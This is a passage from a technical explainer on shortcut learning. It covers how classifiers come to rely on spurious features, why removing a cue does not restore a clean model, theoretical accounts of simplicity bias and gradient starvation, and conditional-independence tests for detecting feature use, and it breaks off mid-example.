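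They present this as a cause that methods using only the test image cannot detect, which is true of the heatmap. But the absence of a square is also a value of the feature, and a bare corner may make a network that has learned to associate the square with sheep more likely to predict cow. If we code a square as $s = +1$ and a bare corner as $s = -1$, the misclassified sheep belongs in the right-hand column of the least-squares table, where the score also has the wrong sign. Pasting a square onto the image and running the same network again would show how much of the error comes from the missing square.

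A further experiment by Bacha and George suggests when the absence of a spurious feature matters. They trained networks on images of dogs, ships and cars, with a coloured square in a varying share of the dog images. As that share grew, the networks soon began to misclassify ships with a pasted square, but they still recognised dogs without one until nearly all the training dogs had squares. This is unsurprising given the proportions of the training images. Every image with a square shows a dog, but if the three classes are equally common and half of the dogs have squares, 20% of the images without a square also show dogs. When 95% of the dogs have squares, that figure falls to about 2%.

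### Why removing the cue does not restore the clean model

Suppose a developer finds that a classifier uses fur colour and hides the colour in every new photograph. In the least-squares example, the biased model then outputs $0.265c$, while the model trained on balanced data outputs $0.5c$. Hiding the colour removes its effect at inference but doesn't change the ear weight that the model learned from the biased data.

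A formula in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose a solver for a given problem, helps to measure the remaining damage. Let $h$ be a trained predictor and $\bar{h}$ the same predictor averaged over the values of the spurious feature. If the spurious feature is no longer informative about the label where the predictor is in use, then

$$E[(h - y)^2] = E[(\bar{h} - y)^2] + E[(h - \bar{h})^2].$$

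The last term is the error due to the cue's variation at inference. For the cat model trained with $r = 0.8$ and used on animals whose colour is unrelated to species, the total error is 0.957, including $w_s^2 = 0.346$ from the last term. Hiding the colour reduces the error to 0.611, compared with 0.5 for the model trained on balanced data. Hiding the cue therefore removes about three quarters of the excess error over the balanced model, and the rest can be removed only by changing the weights.

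In this example, the predicted *categories* recover fully when colour is hidden. Both models give the same answers because $0.265c$ and $0.5c$ always have the same sign, although the model with the smaller weight gives weaker scores. This fails at $r = 1$, where the ear weight is zero and so every score is zero. In a classifier with many core features, the categories may not recover, because biased training data can change those features' weights relative to one another.

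In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found a loss of accuracy. They laid a faint texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object during training. They trained only a simple final classifier on fixed image representations. On test images without the texture, accuracy was 65.9% when the training textures had matched at the chance rate of 10%, and 35.6% when they had always matched. Scaling every score down by the same factor would not have changed which category scored highest, so the shrinkage in the cat example cannot fully explain this drop.

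The drop was also abrupt. After training with a 75% match, accuracy without the overlay was still 62.7%, only about three points lower. On images whose texture pointed to the wrong object, the same change in training lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 44.9%. A moderately biased classifier may therefore appear almost unaffected when tested on images without the cue.

### Why one training run is not enough

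Least squares gives one answer for each training set if the equations have a unique solution. A neural network trained twice on the same photographs usually ends up with different weights each time, because training involves random choices. A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, fixes these choices.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output for a given input after one training run as the expected output plus noise from that run. If we train one network on biased data and one on balanced data with different seeds, their outputs differ by the training effect plus the difference between the two noise terms. With $K$ independent runs on each training set and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the average outputs has variance $2\sigma^2/K$. Testing on more photographs does not remove this noise,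 because all predictions from one network share the same training run and their noise is correlated.

This noise can be large on data unlike the training data, where relying on a spurious feature would cause errors. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared speech-recognition models that differed only in their random seed. Across six seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those used in training. On a different collection of recordings it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first set did worst on the second. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already reported such variation among models that performed about equally well on ordinary test data, when they were tested under conditions that matter in practice.

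Averages can also hide differences between training runs. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), image models learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. They all started from the same pretrained weights, and only the batching of the training examples varied. For two of the model configurations, most of the five seeds did well on all three sets of unfamiliar images, while one or two did much worse on all three, so the mean didn't describe any of the individual models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues ask how the whole distribution of outputs changes with the training data, and note that it can change drastically while the mean stays the same.

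Both training runs can also use the same seed. Recolouring photographs doesn't change their number or order, so the two runs can start from the same weights and group the photographs into the same batches. Any difference in output then comes from the recolouring. This comparison shows how one particular network would have turned out with other data, which *MAGIC* (2025) treats as a separate question from how networks trained on such data turn out on average. A developer investigating one deployed classifier may want the answer to the first question. A claim about what a training set does in general requires many seeds, and averaging the same-seed differences across them gives the training effect defined above.

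Yang and colleagues describe a separate training run for each cue, so chance variation between runs could explain some of the differences they report. They tested three tags on two sets of mathematics problems. On tagged problems, training with the tag raised the search rate in all six cases, by 7.5 to 38.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On untagged problems, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others, by at most 1.1 points, and a different seed could easily have produced changes of that size.

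## Why does training give weight to a spurious feature?

In the least-squares example, colour gained weight only because the ear measurement was noisy. Neural networks can come to rely on a spurious feature even when a core feature predicts every training label, because they learn their weights differently. Least squares solves for the best weights directly. Neural networks usually use gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them a short step in the direction that most reduces the loss. The loss measures how badly the outputs fit the training labels. A feature that quickly reduces the loss gains weight early, which leaves less loss for the other features to reduce.

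### The shrinking gradient

Developers usually train classifiers with the logistic loss or with cross-entropy, its extension to more than two categories. Let $f(x)$ be the score for an input $x$ and $y = \pm 1$ its label. The margin $\gamma = y f(x)$ is positive if the classification is correct, and it grows with the confidence of the score. The loss on one example and its gradient with respect to the weights $w$ are

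$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-\gamma}), \qquad \nabla_w \ell = -\,\psi(-\gamma)\; y\, \nabla_w f(x), \qquad \psi(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The factor $\psi(-\gamma)$ sets how strongly an example with margin $\gamma$ moves the weights. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.018 at a margin of 4, and close to 1 for an example the classifier gets badly wrong. Once the classifier fits an example confidently, that example barely changes any weight, including the weights of features the classifier has not yet learned.

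The score is again $w_c c + w_s s$, with fur colour $s = \pm 1$, but the ear measurement is now $c = 0.1y$. Ears predict the species perfectly, but their values are small, as they might be for a small part of a photograph. If every cat is dark and every dog is light, each training step changes $w_c$ by exactly a tenth as much as $w_s$. When both weights start at zero, the ear weight therefore stays at a tenth of the colour weight. Since $c$ is also a tenth the size of $s$, ears contribute 1% as much to the score as colour does. Longer training doesn't change that ratio, because the two gradients shrink in proportion.

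Exceptions change this. Let a share $\lambda$ of the animals have the "wrong" colour for their species. While the ear weight is still close to zero, the average push on the colour weight is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\psi(-w_s) - \lambda\,\psi(w_s),$$

which falls to zero at $w_s = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, or about 2.2 for $\lambda = 0.1$. At that point, the push on the ear weight is $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times its initial value. That is 36% if a tenth of the animals are exceptions and only 4% if a hundredth are. Half of the remaining push comes from the exceptions, few as they are, because their margins are negative.

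With enough further training steps, this linear model comes to rely mainly on ears, since only they separate all the examples. The colour weight falls to about 1.1 but never to zero. This fits Park and colleagues' texture experiment, where a minority of mismatched training images prevented most of the loss of accuracy.

### What makes a feature easy to learn

At the start of training every margin is near zero, so in a linear model the push on the weight of a feature with value $v$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}E[yv]$. A feature therefore gains weight faster if it is strongly associated with the label or if its values are large. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from Colored-MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. A network was trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour matched the correct group 90% of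 the time. Colour accounted for 25.43% of the variance in the images, and the digit group for 16.61%. The network learned colour quickly, and the digits became dominant only later.

A neural network must also compute a feature from the pixels before it can give that feature weight, and some features need very little computation. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen varied colour, shape and texture in artificial images. According to the summary in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), training increased reliance on relevant features that could already be partly decoded from an untrained network, and it could suppress reliance on features correlated with them.

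Shah and colleagues study simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The simplest features need only one piece, a single threshold. A feature whose two classes alternate in seven bands along a line is more complex because it needs six.

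In one experiment, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but all four network designs trained on 50,000 stacked images relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from a random class left their scores essentially unchanged, while replacing the digit in the same way reduced the networks to guessing.

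Here the digit was also the better predictor, so it is not surprising that networks preferred it. A second experiment removed that advantage. One input gave 95% accuracy with a single threshold, while each of the others gave 100% but required the network to separate seven bands of values. Networks trained without the simple input learned the bands and scored 100% on test data. When the simple input was included, networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when that input was randomised. Their accuracy on the training data was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions to the simple threshold without learning the rule that covered them, presumably by memorising them. Exceptions therefore push a network towards the core feature only if it has no easier way to fit them.

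The idea that real spurious features tend to be simple is a further hypothesis, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. It seems reasonable for fur colour and copyright tags, but less so for a hospital's mix of patients.

### From gradient starvation to later theory

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which argues that frequent features take up most of the learning, so a network may never learn a rare feature, however informative. Its exact formulas assume that each class contains a single data point. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) for networks approximated as linear in their weights. They showed that cross-entropy couples the learning of different features even when the features are perpendicular. In the cat example, colour and ears have separate weights, but the shared factor $\psi(-\gamma)$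 couples their learning because every margin depends on both.

Later work made these claims more precise and more conditional. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues objected that the earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

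Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that whether training favours a spurious feature depends partly on the amount of data. They compare learning to compressing the training labels into a rule and the corrections it needs, with the shortest total length preferred. A colour rule that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.469 bits of correction per photograph, or 469 bits for 1,000 photographs and 4,690 for 10,000. Suppose an ear rule needs no corrections but takes 2,000 more bits to describe. The total is then shorter with the colour rule for 1,000 photographs and with the ear rule for 10,000. If colour always matched species, the colour rule would need no corrections either, so no amount of data would favour the ear rule.

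On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues' networks selected features in the order this theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can do harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

### A theorem about a spurious feature and XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that has to construct its core feature during training. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they match. The third number, the spurious feature, equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$. The remaining numbers are random.

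Neither of the first two numbers correlates with the label by itself. To compute XOR, the network needs hidden units that respond to particular combinations of the two, whereas it can use the third number straight away. The network has one hidden layer of $p$ units and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x).$$

Each training step adjusts both layers using a fresh batch of $m$ examples. For each unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar track the signal, which is the part of $w_j$ that points in the direction XOR requires, and the unit's weight on the third number.

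Training begins with a very short stage in which each unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as its output weight $a_j$. From then on, every active unit pushes the score towards the third number's value. In the second stage, the weight on the third number grows exponentially. The signal also grows in proportion to its own size, but it starts this stage smaller by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of the stage, the network's answer on almost every input is the third number.

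The spurious weight begins to suppress the signal only in the last stage, which takes up most of the training. Examples whose third number agrees with the label then have margins near $\bar\gamma$, the average squared weight on the third number, and the exceptions have margins near $-\bar\gamma$. For the large majority, the factor $\psi(-\gamma)$ is therefore about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$. This factor also multiplies the growth of the signal, so a larger spurious weight makes the signal grow exponentially more slowly. The exceptions still have large gradients, but they are too rare to matter under the theorem's assumptions.

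In full, the conditions are

$$\frac{\log d}{d^{C}} \ll \eta \ll \frac{1}{\log^{3} d}, \qquad \log^{5} d \ll p \ll d^{C}, \qquad d^{-C/2} \ll \theta \ll \log^{-5C} d,$$

$$m \gg \frac{d \log^{6} d}{\theta^{2}}, \qquad \lambda \ll \frac{1}{\log d}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\theta$ is the size of the initial weights, $C$ is a large constant, and $a \ll b$ means that $a/b$ goes to zero as $d$ grows. After about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, or slightly fewer for larger initial weights, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ the network's accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on examples where the third number agrees with the label and at most $d^{-C}$ on examples where it disagrees. Margalit Glasgow proved earlier that the same kind of network can learn XOR in about as many steps if the spurious feature is absent.

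The result describes the network at a particular step, and does not rule out that much longer training would recover the signal. It also requires the share of exceptions to shrink as $d$ grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised analysis of a single unit, in which the signal eventually overtakes the spurious weight for any $\lambda$ between 0 and ½. The signal's growth rate is

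$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 0.40 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.09 for $\lambda = 0.01$. In simulations with enough exceptions, the weight on the third number rose and then fell, and several units picked up XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept responding to the third number, much as the linear cat model kept some weight on colour.

The proof covers only two-layer networks whose inputs are lists of $\pm 1$ values, with one spurious feature competing with one core feature. Each batch also contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise exceptions the way the networks in Shah and colleagues' second experiment apparently did.

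### Training as a game between examples

Li and colleagues describe the competition as a game. Each training example is a player, and its strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly trains. They assume that the network already contains two separate subnetworks, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss after an update. If $g$, a number between 0 and 1, measures the interference between the subnetworks, the payoffs before either has had much training are, up to a common scale:

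| | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example follows the core strategy | $1$ | $-g$ |
| Example follows the shortcut strategy | $g$ | $1$ |

Examples switch to the strategy with the higher payoff, apart from occasional random switches. If half the examples follow each strategy and each update averages over all of them, the core strategy has a payoff of $(1-g)/2$ and the shortcut strategy has a payoff of $(1+g)/2$. The core strategy has the higher payoff only when its share of examples exceeds $(1+g)/2$, which is 75% for $g = 0.5$. Li and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how far the two subnetworks have been trained, every example follows the shortcut strategy in the long run if updates are averaged over the full dataset. The shortcut strategy's advantage comes partly from the assumption that interference lowers the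 core strategy's payoff and raises the shortcut strategy's.

Small random batches reverse the result if the dataset is large enough and the shortcut subnetwork already has a sufficient lead. Some batches happen to contain mostly core-strategy examples, and training on them achieves nearly the full reduction in loss that the core strategy offers. At this point, that reduction is larger than the one the shortcut offers, because training the shortcut has already removed much of the loss it can.

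This is compatible with the XOR theorem, in which the spurious feature dominates under batch training, because the theorem requires batches so large that their average gradient is close to that of the whole distribution. Its setting is therefore more like Li and colleagues' full-dataset case. The two accounts do disagree about the effect of early shortcut learning. In the XOR model, a larger spurious weight reduces the gradient available to the signal, whereas in the game, which uses squared loss, more training of the shortcut subnetwork raises the payoff to the core strategy. The XOR analysis is the better guide to this effect in ordinary classifiers because it derives the coupling from the logistic loss and a specified network, while the way the subnetworks interfere is an assumption of the game.

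Li and colleagues' experiment offers modest support for the effect of batch size. On Colored-MNIST with some added noise, test accuracy was 97.10% with full-dataset updates and 98.06% with batches of 128. Colour and digit had the same association in the test images as in the training images, so the difference of about one point does not directly measure reliance on colour. Their plots of the examples' gradients are more relevant, and show that the gradients separated mainly by colour after full-dataset training but mainly by digit after small-batch training.

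### Watching feature use change during training

These theories predict the order in which a network learns features, and researchers can check this by testing the network repeatedly as it trains. In 2022, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues did this in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, using the observational test from Reimers and colleagues' earlier work. The test counts a feature as used if the feature and the prediction remain associated among examples with the same label. They applied three statistical versions of the test and took the majority result.

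Their simplest task had 100 inputs. Half of the examples were lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the other half had the sign of either the first or the last number flipped, so only those two inputs carried information about the class. At the start of training, the test counted a 0.26 share of the inputs as used. After 13 passes through the data, the network had an almost straight decision boundary and matched a linear classifier's accuracy of 86.9%. It stayed at that accuracy for about 20 passes, during which the test counted three inputs as used. The boundary then began to bend and accuracy rose. From pass 45 the share was 0.02, exactly the two informative inputs. The network found the simple solution first, consistent with simplicity bias, but in this case it later found a better one.

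The results for handwritten threes and eights were less clear. The features were an image's distances to 20 average images, ten of digits and ten of clothing. The network used most of them at first and dropped more than half by the end of training. Late in training it relied mainly on the distances to the average three, eight and, unexpectedly, six. Accuracy barely improved after 70 passes through the data, yet feature use kept changing, so stable accuracy does not show that a network has stopped changing which features it uses.

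Penzel and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to distinguish melanoma from benign moles, using over 33,000 images from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images. One network started from random weights and the other from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers tested which of twelve features each network used. According to the test, the pre-trained network used a quarter of them before it had seen any skin images, and the other used none. After about 200 batches, both used around 60%.

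Both networks relied heavily on the lesion's colour. The pre-trained one seemed to rely more on irregular borders, and the one trained from scratch on dermoscopic structures, which are patterns visible under a skin microscope. A second network trained from scratch gave very similar results. Initialisation therefore appears to affect which medical features a network learns, even when the training images are the same. However, both networks learned to use all four bias features (the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and the presence of colourful patches in the image), regardless of initialisation.

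The test also classified the image's archive ID number as a feature the network used, although the number does not appear in the picture. The archive combines several datasets and numbers the images consecutively, so an ID largely indicates an image's source dataset. The source dataset is a confounder, as breed was for fur colour and ear shape, because it determines the ID and also affects the image through factors such as the camera and lighting. A network that responds to the lighting will give predictions that correlate with the ID, even among melanomas alone.

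The networks may also not have used any spurious feature. If one clinic contributed more advanced melanomas than another, a network that used only borders and colours would produce the same correlation. Age and sex raise a similar problem, since a close-up of skin shows them only indirectly. Penzel and colleagues note that their method cannot establish that changing a feature would change the prediction.

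### Is the core feature missing or underweighted?

If a network's output does not respond to the core feature, its hidden layers may never have learned to represent that feature, or they may represent it while the final layer gives it little weight. In the second case, a developer could repair the network by retraining only the final layer.

Some of the theory supports the first explanation. The signal in the hidden units stays close to its small initial size under the conditions of the XOR theorem. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified dataset with one single-threshold feature and one three-band feature. They show that the hidden weights on the three-band feature hardly move. Their experiment with digits and photographs leaves the question open, although it is often taken as evidence for the same explanation, because they showed that the photograph had no effect on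 the scores but did not examine the hidden layers.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed share of exceptions support the second explanation, since separate groups of units represented XOR and the spurious feature. They note that Qiu, Kuang and Goel had reported such separate groups in experiments in 2024. Li and colleagues froze a trained Colored-MNIST network and fitted new final layers to its 32 last hidden units, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. Three units carried the digit group and a different one carried colour. This shows that the features occupied separate units, but not that the network had underweighted the digits. Networks they trained on the same task scored 97% to 98%, well above the 90% that colour alone allows, so the digits probably already had considerable weight at the output.

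Retraining the final layer can also succeed for an uninteresting reason. If an untrained network already allows some decoding of a feature, as Hermann and Lampinen found, then decoding it from a trained network does not prove that training had anything to do with it. A fair test needs an untrained network as a baseline, and a network trained without the spurious feature as an upper reference point:

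| Measurement | If the core feature was never learned | If it was learned but underweighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in hidden units when only the core feature changes | similar to an untrained network | much larger |
| Accuracy of a new final layer, fitted and tested where the spurious feature is uninformative | similar to an untrained network | close to a network trained without the spurious feature |
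| Effect on the output of amplifying the units that carry the core feature | little improvement | better accuracy on the exceptions |

Both explanations could be correct for different strengths of correlation. In Shah and colleagues' images, the digit and photograph always agreed, while the simulations in which XOR emerged regularly included exceptions. To test this, one could train networks on stacked images, varying the share whose halves mismatch, then fit a new final layer to identify the photograph. If the strength of the correlation explains the disagreement, the new layer should do little better than the untrained baseline when the halves always matched, and improve as mismatches become more common.

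## Can the use of a feature be detected from observations alone?

Reimers and colleagues argue for a test that needs no image editing, because some features are hard to edit in isolation. Repainting a cat in a photograph is fairly easy, but making a skin lesion more symmetric is harder, because any edit also changes its area, average colour or border length, and different edits change these by different amounts. The test uses three values for each image in an ordinary labelled set: the feature, the classifier's score and the true label. It requires no retraining or access to the weights, so it also works on a commercial system that returns only scores.

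### From a common cause to a test

The test rests on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two variables are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third variable causes both. In the graph that Reimers and colleagues draw for training and inference, the prediction $P$ cannot cause the feature $X$, and the only variable that could cause both is the ground truth $GT$. They therefore condition on it by comparing only images with the same label. If they still find dependence,

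$$X \not\perp\!\!\!\perp P \mid GT,$$

they conclude that $X$ causes $P$.

The rules of d-separation lead to the same conclusion and make the assumptions easier to see. Suppose we test one trained network, so the weights are constant, and the graph has no arrow from $X$ to $P$. Then every open path between $X$ and $P$ runs through $GT$, and conditioning on $GT$ blocks it, so $X$ and $P$ must be independent among images with the same label. If they are dependent in the data, either the arrow exists or the graph is wrong in some other way. Independence wouldn't rule out the arrow, because an arrow allows dependence but doesn't guarantee it.

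In practice, the investigator does the following:

1. Choose a feature and measure it in every test image.
2. Run the classifier on the images and record its scores.
3. Group the images by their true label.
4. Test whether the feature and the score are dependent within the groups.
5. Conclude that the classifier uses the feature if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance. The p-value is the probability of finding dependence at least this strong if the two variables are in fact independent.

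Reimers and colleagues checked this on the box-and-cross images, where they could see from the network's single filter which pattern it used. Dark pixels had the value 0 and light pixels 0.9, with random noise between 0 and 0.1 added to every pixel. After training on 10,000 images, the network classified every test image correctly. All seven patterns had tracked the output almost perfectly over all images, but within the classes, only the pattern in the filter had a p-value below the 0.05 threshold. Its p-value was 0.000, and those of the other six were between 0.384 and 0.980.

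The test works because the pixels are noisy. Among images that show a box, only the pixel noise varies. The noise in the pixels that the network's filter matches affects both the network's score and the measured value of the matching pattern. The noise in a pattern on other pixels is unrelated to the score. Without noise, each pattern would have the same value in every box, so the test could not detect which pattern the network uses.

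### Choosing a test of dependence

For the boxes and crosses, Reimers and colleagues used partial correlation. They subtracted the class average from each feature value and each score, then measured the correlation between the remainders. Partial correlation detects only straight-line relations. If a classifier gives high scores to very dark and very light cats and low scores to grey ones, the correlation can be zero even though colour strongly affects the scores.

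Kernel tests can detect such relations. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values $a$ and $b$ are, typically

$$k(a, b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which is 1 if they are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) goes through all pairs of images and checks whether pairs with similar feature values also tend to have similar scores. The result depends on the width $\sigma$, which investigators often set to the median distance between the observed values. The test also becomes slow for large datasets. The randomized conditional correlation test (RCoT) approximates a related kernel test in time proportional to the number of images.

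Nearest-neighbour tests instead estimate conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the score once the label is known. It is zero exactly when the feature and the score are independent given the label. The tests compute the estimate from the distances between each image's values and those of its nearest neighbours.

To get a p-value, the investigator can shuffle the feature values among images with the same label, recompute the statistic, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling breaks any link between feature and score within a class but preserves each one's link to the label.

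These tests often disagree, so Reimers, Penzel and colleagues ran three in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021) and counted a feature as used if at least two were significant. Penzel and colleagues adopted the same rule, partly because of a theorem by Shah and Peters in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). The theorem implies that if a test reports dependence at most 5% of the time for *every* conditionally independent distribution of continuous variables, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than a test that ignores the data. As *Why testing conditional independence is so hard?* explains, for every dependent distribution there is a conditionally independent one that the test can't reliably tell apart from it. For instance, the tenth decimal place of the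 conditioning variable might determine both other variables, and a finite sample wouldn't reveal this.

The theorem does not apply directly to the test that Reimers and colleagues proposed, because that test conditions on a label that is either "cat" or "dog", which has no decimal places where information could be hidden. Conditioning on the label means running an ordinary independence test for each species, and shuffling within species keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level. The theorem becomes relevant if an investigator also conditions on something continuous, such as the patient's age. Even then, according to *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, it doesn't seem to explain why popular tests so often fail on real data.

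Voting among the three tests can correct an error in one of them, but not an error in the graph. If breed links fur colour to ear shape among cats, all three tests may correctly detect the dependence, and the conclusion that the classifier uses colour will still be wrong.

### Features that hardly vary within a class

The least-squares classifier from earlier, with score $P = w_c c + w_s s$ for ear measurement $c$ and fur colour $s$, lets us check the inference exactly. Among animals with the same label $y$, the covariance of colour and score is

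$$\mathrm{Cov}(s, P \mid y) = w_s\,\mathrm{Var}(s \mid y) + w_c\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, c \mid y).$$

In that example, ears and colour were independent given the species, so the last term is zero. Colour is $\pm 1$ with an average of $ry$ for species $y$, so its variance within a species is $1 - r^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s, P \mid y) = w_s(1 - r^2).$$

For $r = 0.8$, this is $0.588 \times 0.36 \approx 0.21$, and the test would correctly detect that the classifier uses colour. For $r = 1$, least squares puts a weight of 1 on colour and 0 on ears, so the classifier uses only colour. Yet the covariance is zero, because every cat is dark and every dog is light.

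Just below $r = 1$, the problem is less severe than this formula suggests. The covariance shrinks, but so does the ear weight, and the *correlation* between colour and score within each species is exactly $r$. The difficulty is finding animals with the unusual colour for their species. At $r = 0.99$, one animal in 200 has it, so a random test set of 200 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none.

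However, the test images can come from a different source than the training images. If the investigator collects equal numbers of dark and light animals of each species, the variance of $s$ within a species is 1, and the covariance equals $w_s$ regardless of the training data.

The bird experiment by Reimers and colleagues seems to have this problem. They restricted a bird species classifier to two species, the white-crowned sparrow and the white-throated sparrow. Birdwatchers tell them apart mainly by the white-throated sparrow's white throat and yellow lores, the patches between the eye and the bill. Reimers and colleagues measured the area and average hue of each marking in 120 images and ran RCoT with a threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the lores were 0.406 for area and 0.446 for hue, and those for the throat were 0.404 for area and 0.330 for hue. They concluded that the classifier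 uses none of these features, and considered this unsurprising because neural networks often rely on features that people find hard to interpret.

But a bird's species almost completely determines whether it *has* yellow lores. Among white-throated sparrows, the test can only compare birds with larger and smaller patches, and among white-crowned sparrows there is little to compare. A classifier that only checked for a yellow patch, regardless of size, could have produced these results.

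### Causes that the label does not capture

The term $w_c\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, c \mid y)$ is zero only if nothing besides the species links colour to ears. Suppose that 20 of 100 cats are Siamese, with light fur and larger ears than the rest, and that a classifier scores each cat as $0.5c$:

| Cats | Number | Ear measurement $c$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siamese, light | 20 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Other breeds, light | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
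| Other breeds, dark | 72 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average score is 0.86 for light cats and 0.5 for dark ones. Colour and score are dependent among cats even though this classifier gives colour no weight. Breed causes both, and conditioning on the label "cat" does not hold breed constant.

The same confounding can also hide a feature that the classifier uses. If we add a colour weight of 0.179, with dark fur as $+1$ and light fur as $-1$, the average score becomes 0.68 for both colours. The direct effect of colour cancels the association that comes from breed, so partial correlation would detect no dependence. A kernel test might still detect it, because the light cats' scores are more spread out.

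This kind of confounding makes the results for photographs of everyday objects hard to interpret. Reimers and colleagues tested two published classifiers, ML-GCN and SRN, on the validation images of MS COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. They used RCoT with a threshold of 0.001 because they were testing so many classes. These are the numbers of classes for which each feature counted as used:

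| Feature of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Upper or lower half of the image | 25 | 32 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half of the image | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is reassuring because the test found an effect for only one class, computer mice. ML-GCN was trained on randomly mirrored images, which should have made left and right interchangeable. The exact horizontal position mattered more often, which is unsurprising because mirroring does not make the edge of an image equivalent to its centre.

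An object close to the camera looks larger and, in many photographs, also stands lower in the frame. A classifier that responded to an object's size and ignored its position would therefore still give scores that depend statistically on vertical position. Reimers and colleagues infer that ML-GCN does not recognise objects independently of where they are, and they prefer it to SRN because fewer of its classes showed a significant dependence on position. Both conclusions may be correct, but camera distance could explain some of the results in the table, and counting significant classes is a fairly rough way to compare two classifiers.

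A coarse label causes a similar problem. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, examined networks that classify cauliflowers in drone images as ready or not ready to harvest. Among plants with the same label, one network's scores depended on the recording date. They treat this as a bias from the conditions in which the images were taken. However, plants with the same label can differ in maturity, because the label records only whether a plant is ready. A plant that was not ready on 30 August was probably closer to being ready than one that was not ready on 23 August, so a network that responded only to how mature the plants looked would also tend to give later images higher scores.

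### When the features determine the label

Conditioning on the label can also create a dependence. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the label be $y = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, which is 1 if either coin is 1. A classifier predicts $P = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Over all examples, $x_2$ and $P$ are independent.

Among examples with $y = 1$, three combinations of $(x_1, x_2)$ are equally likely: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. If $P = 0$, then $x_2$ must be 1, because $y = 1$ requires at least one feature to be 1. If $P = 1$, then $x_2$ is 1 only half the time. The correlation between $x_2$ and $P$ in this group is $-0.5$, and with enough data any reasonable test will indicate that the classifier uses $x_2$.

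This happens because both coins cause the label. In the graph that Reimers and colleagues assume, the arrows instead run from the ground truth to the features. Their graph is plausible when an animal's species determines its ears and fur. It is less plausible when an annotator labels an image based on what it shows, for example by marking a lesion as suspicious if it is asymmetric *or* has an irregular border. Reichenbach's principle must also be applied carefully here, because the two variables are dependent only in a group that we selected by their common effect.

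Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical version. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,$$

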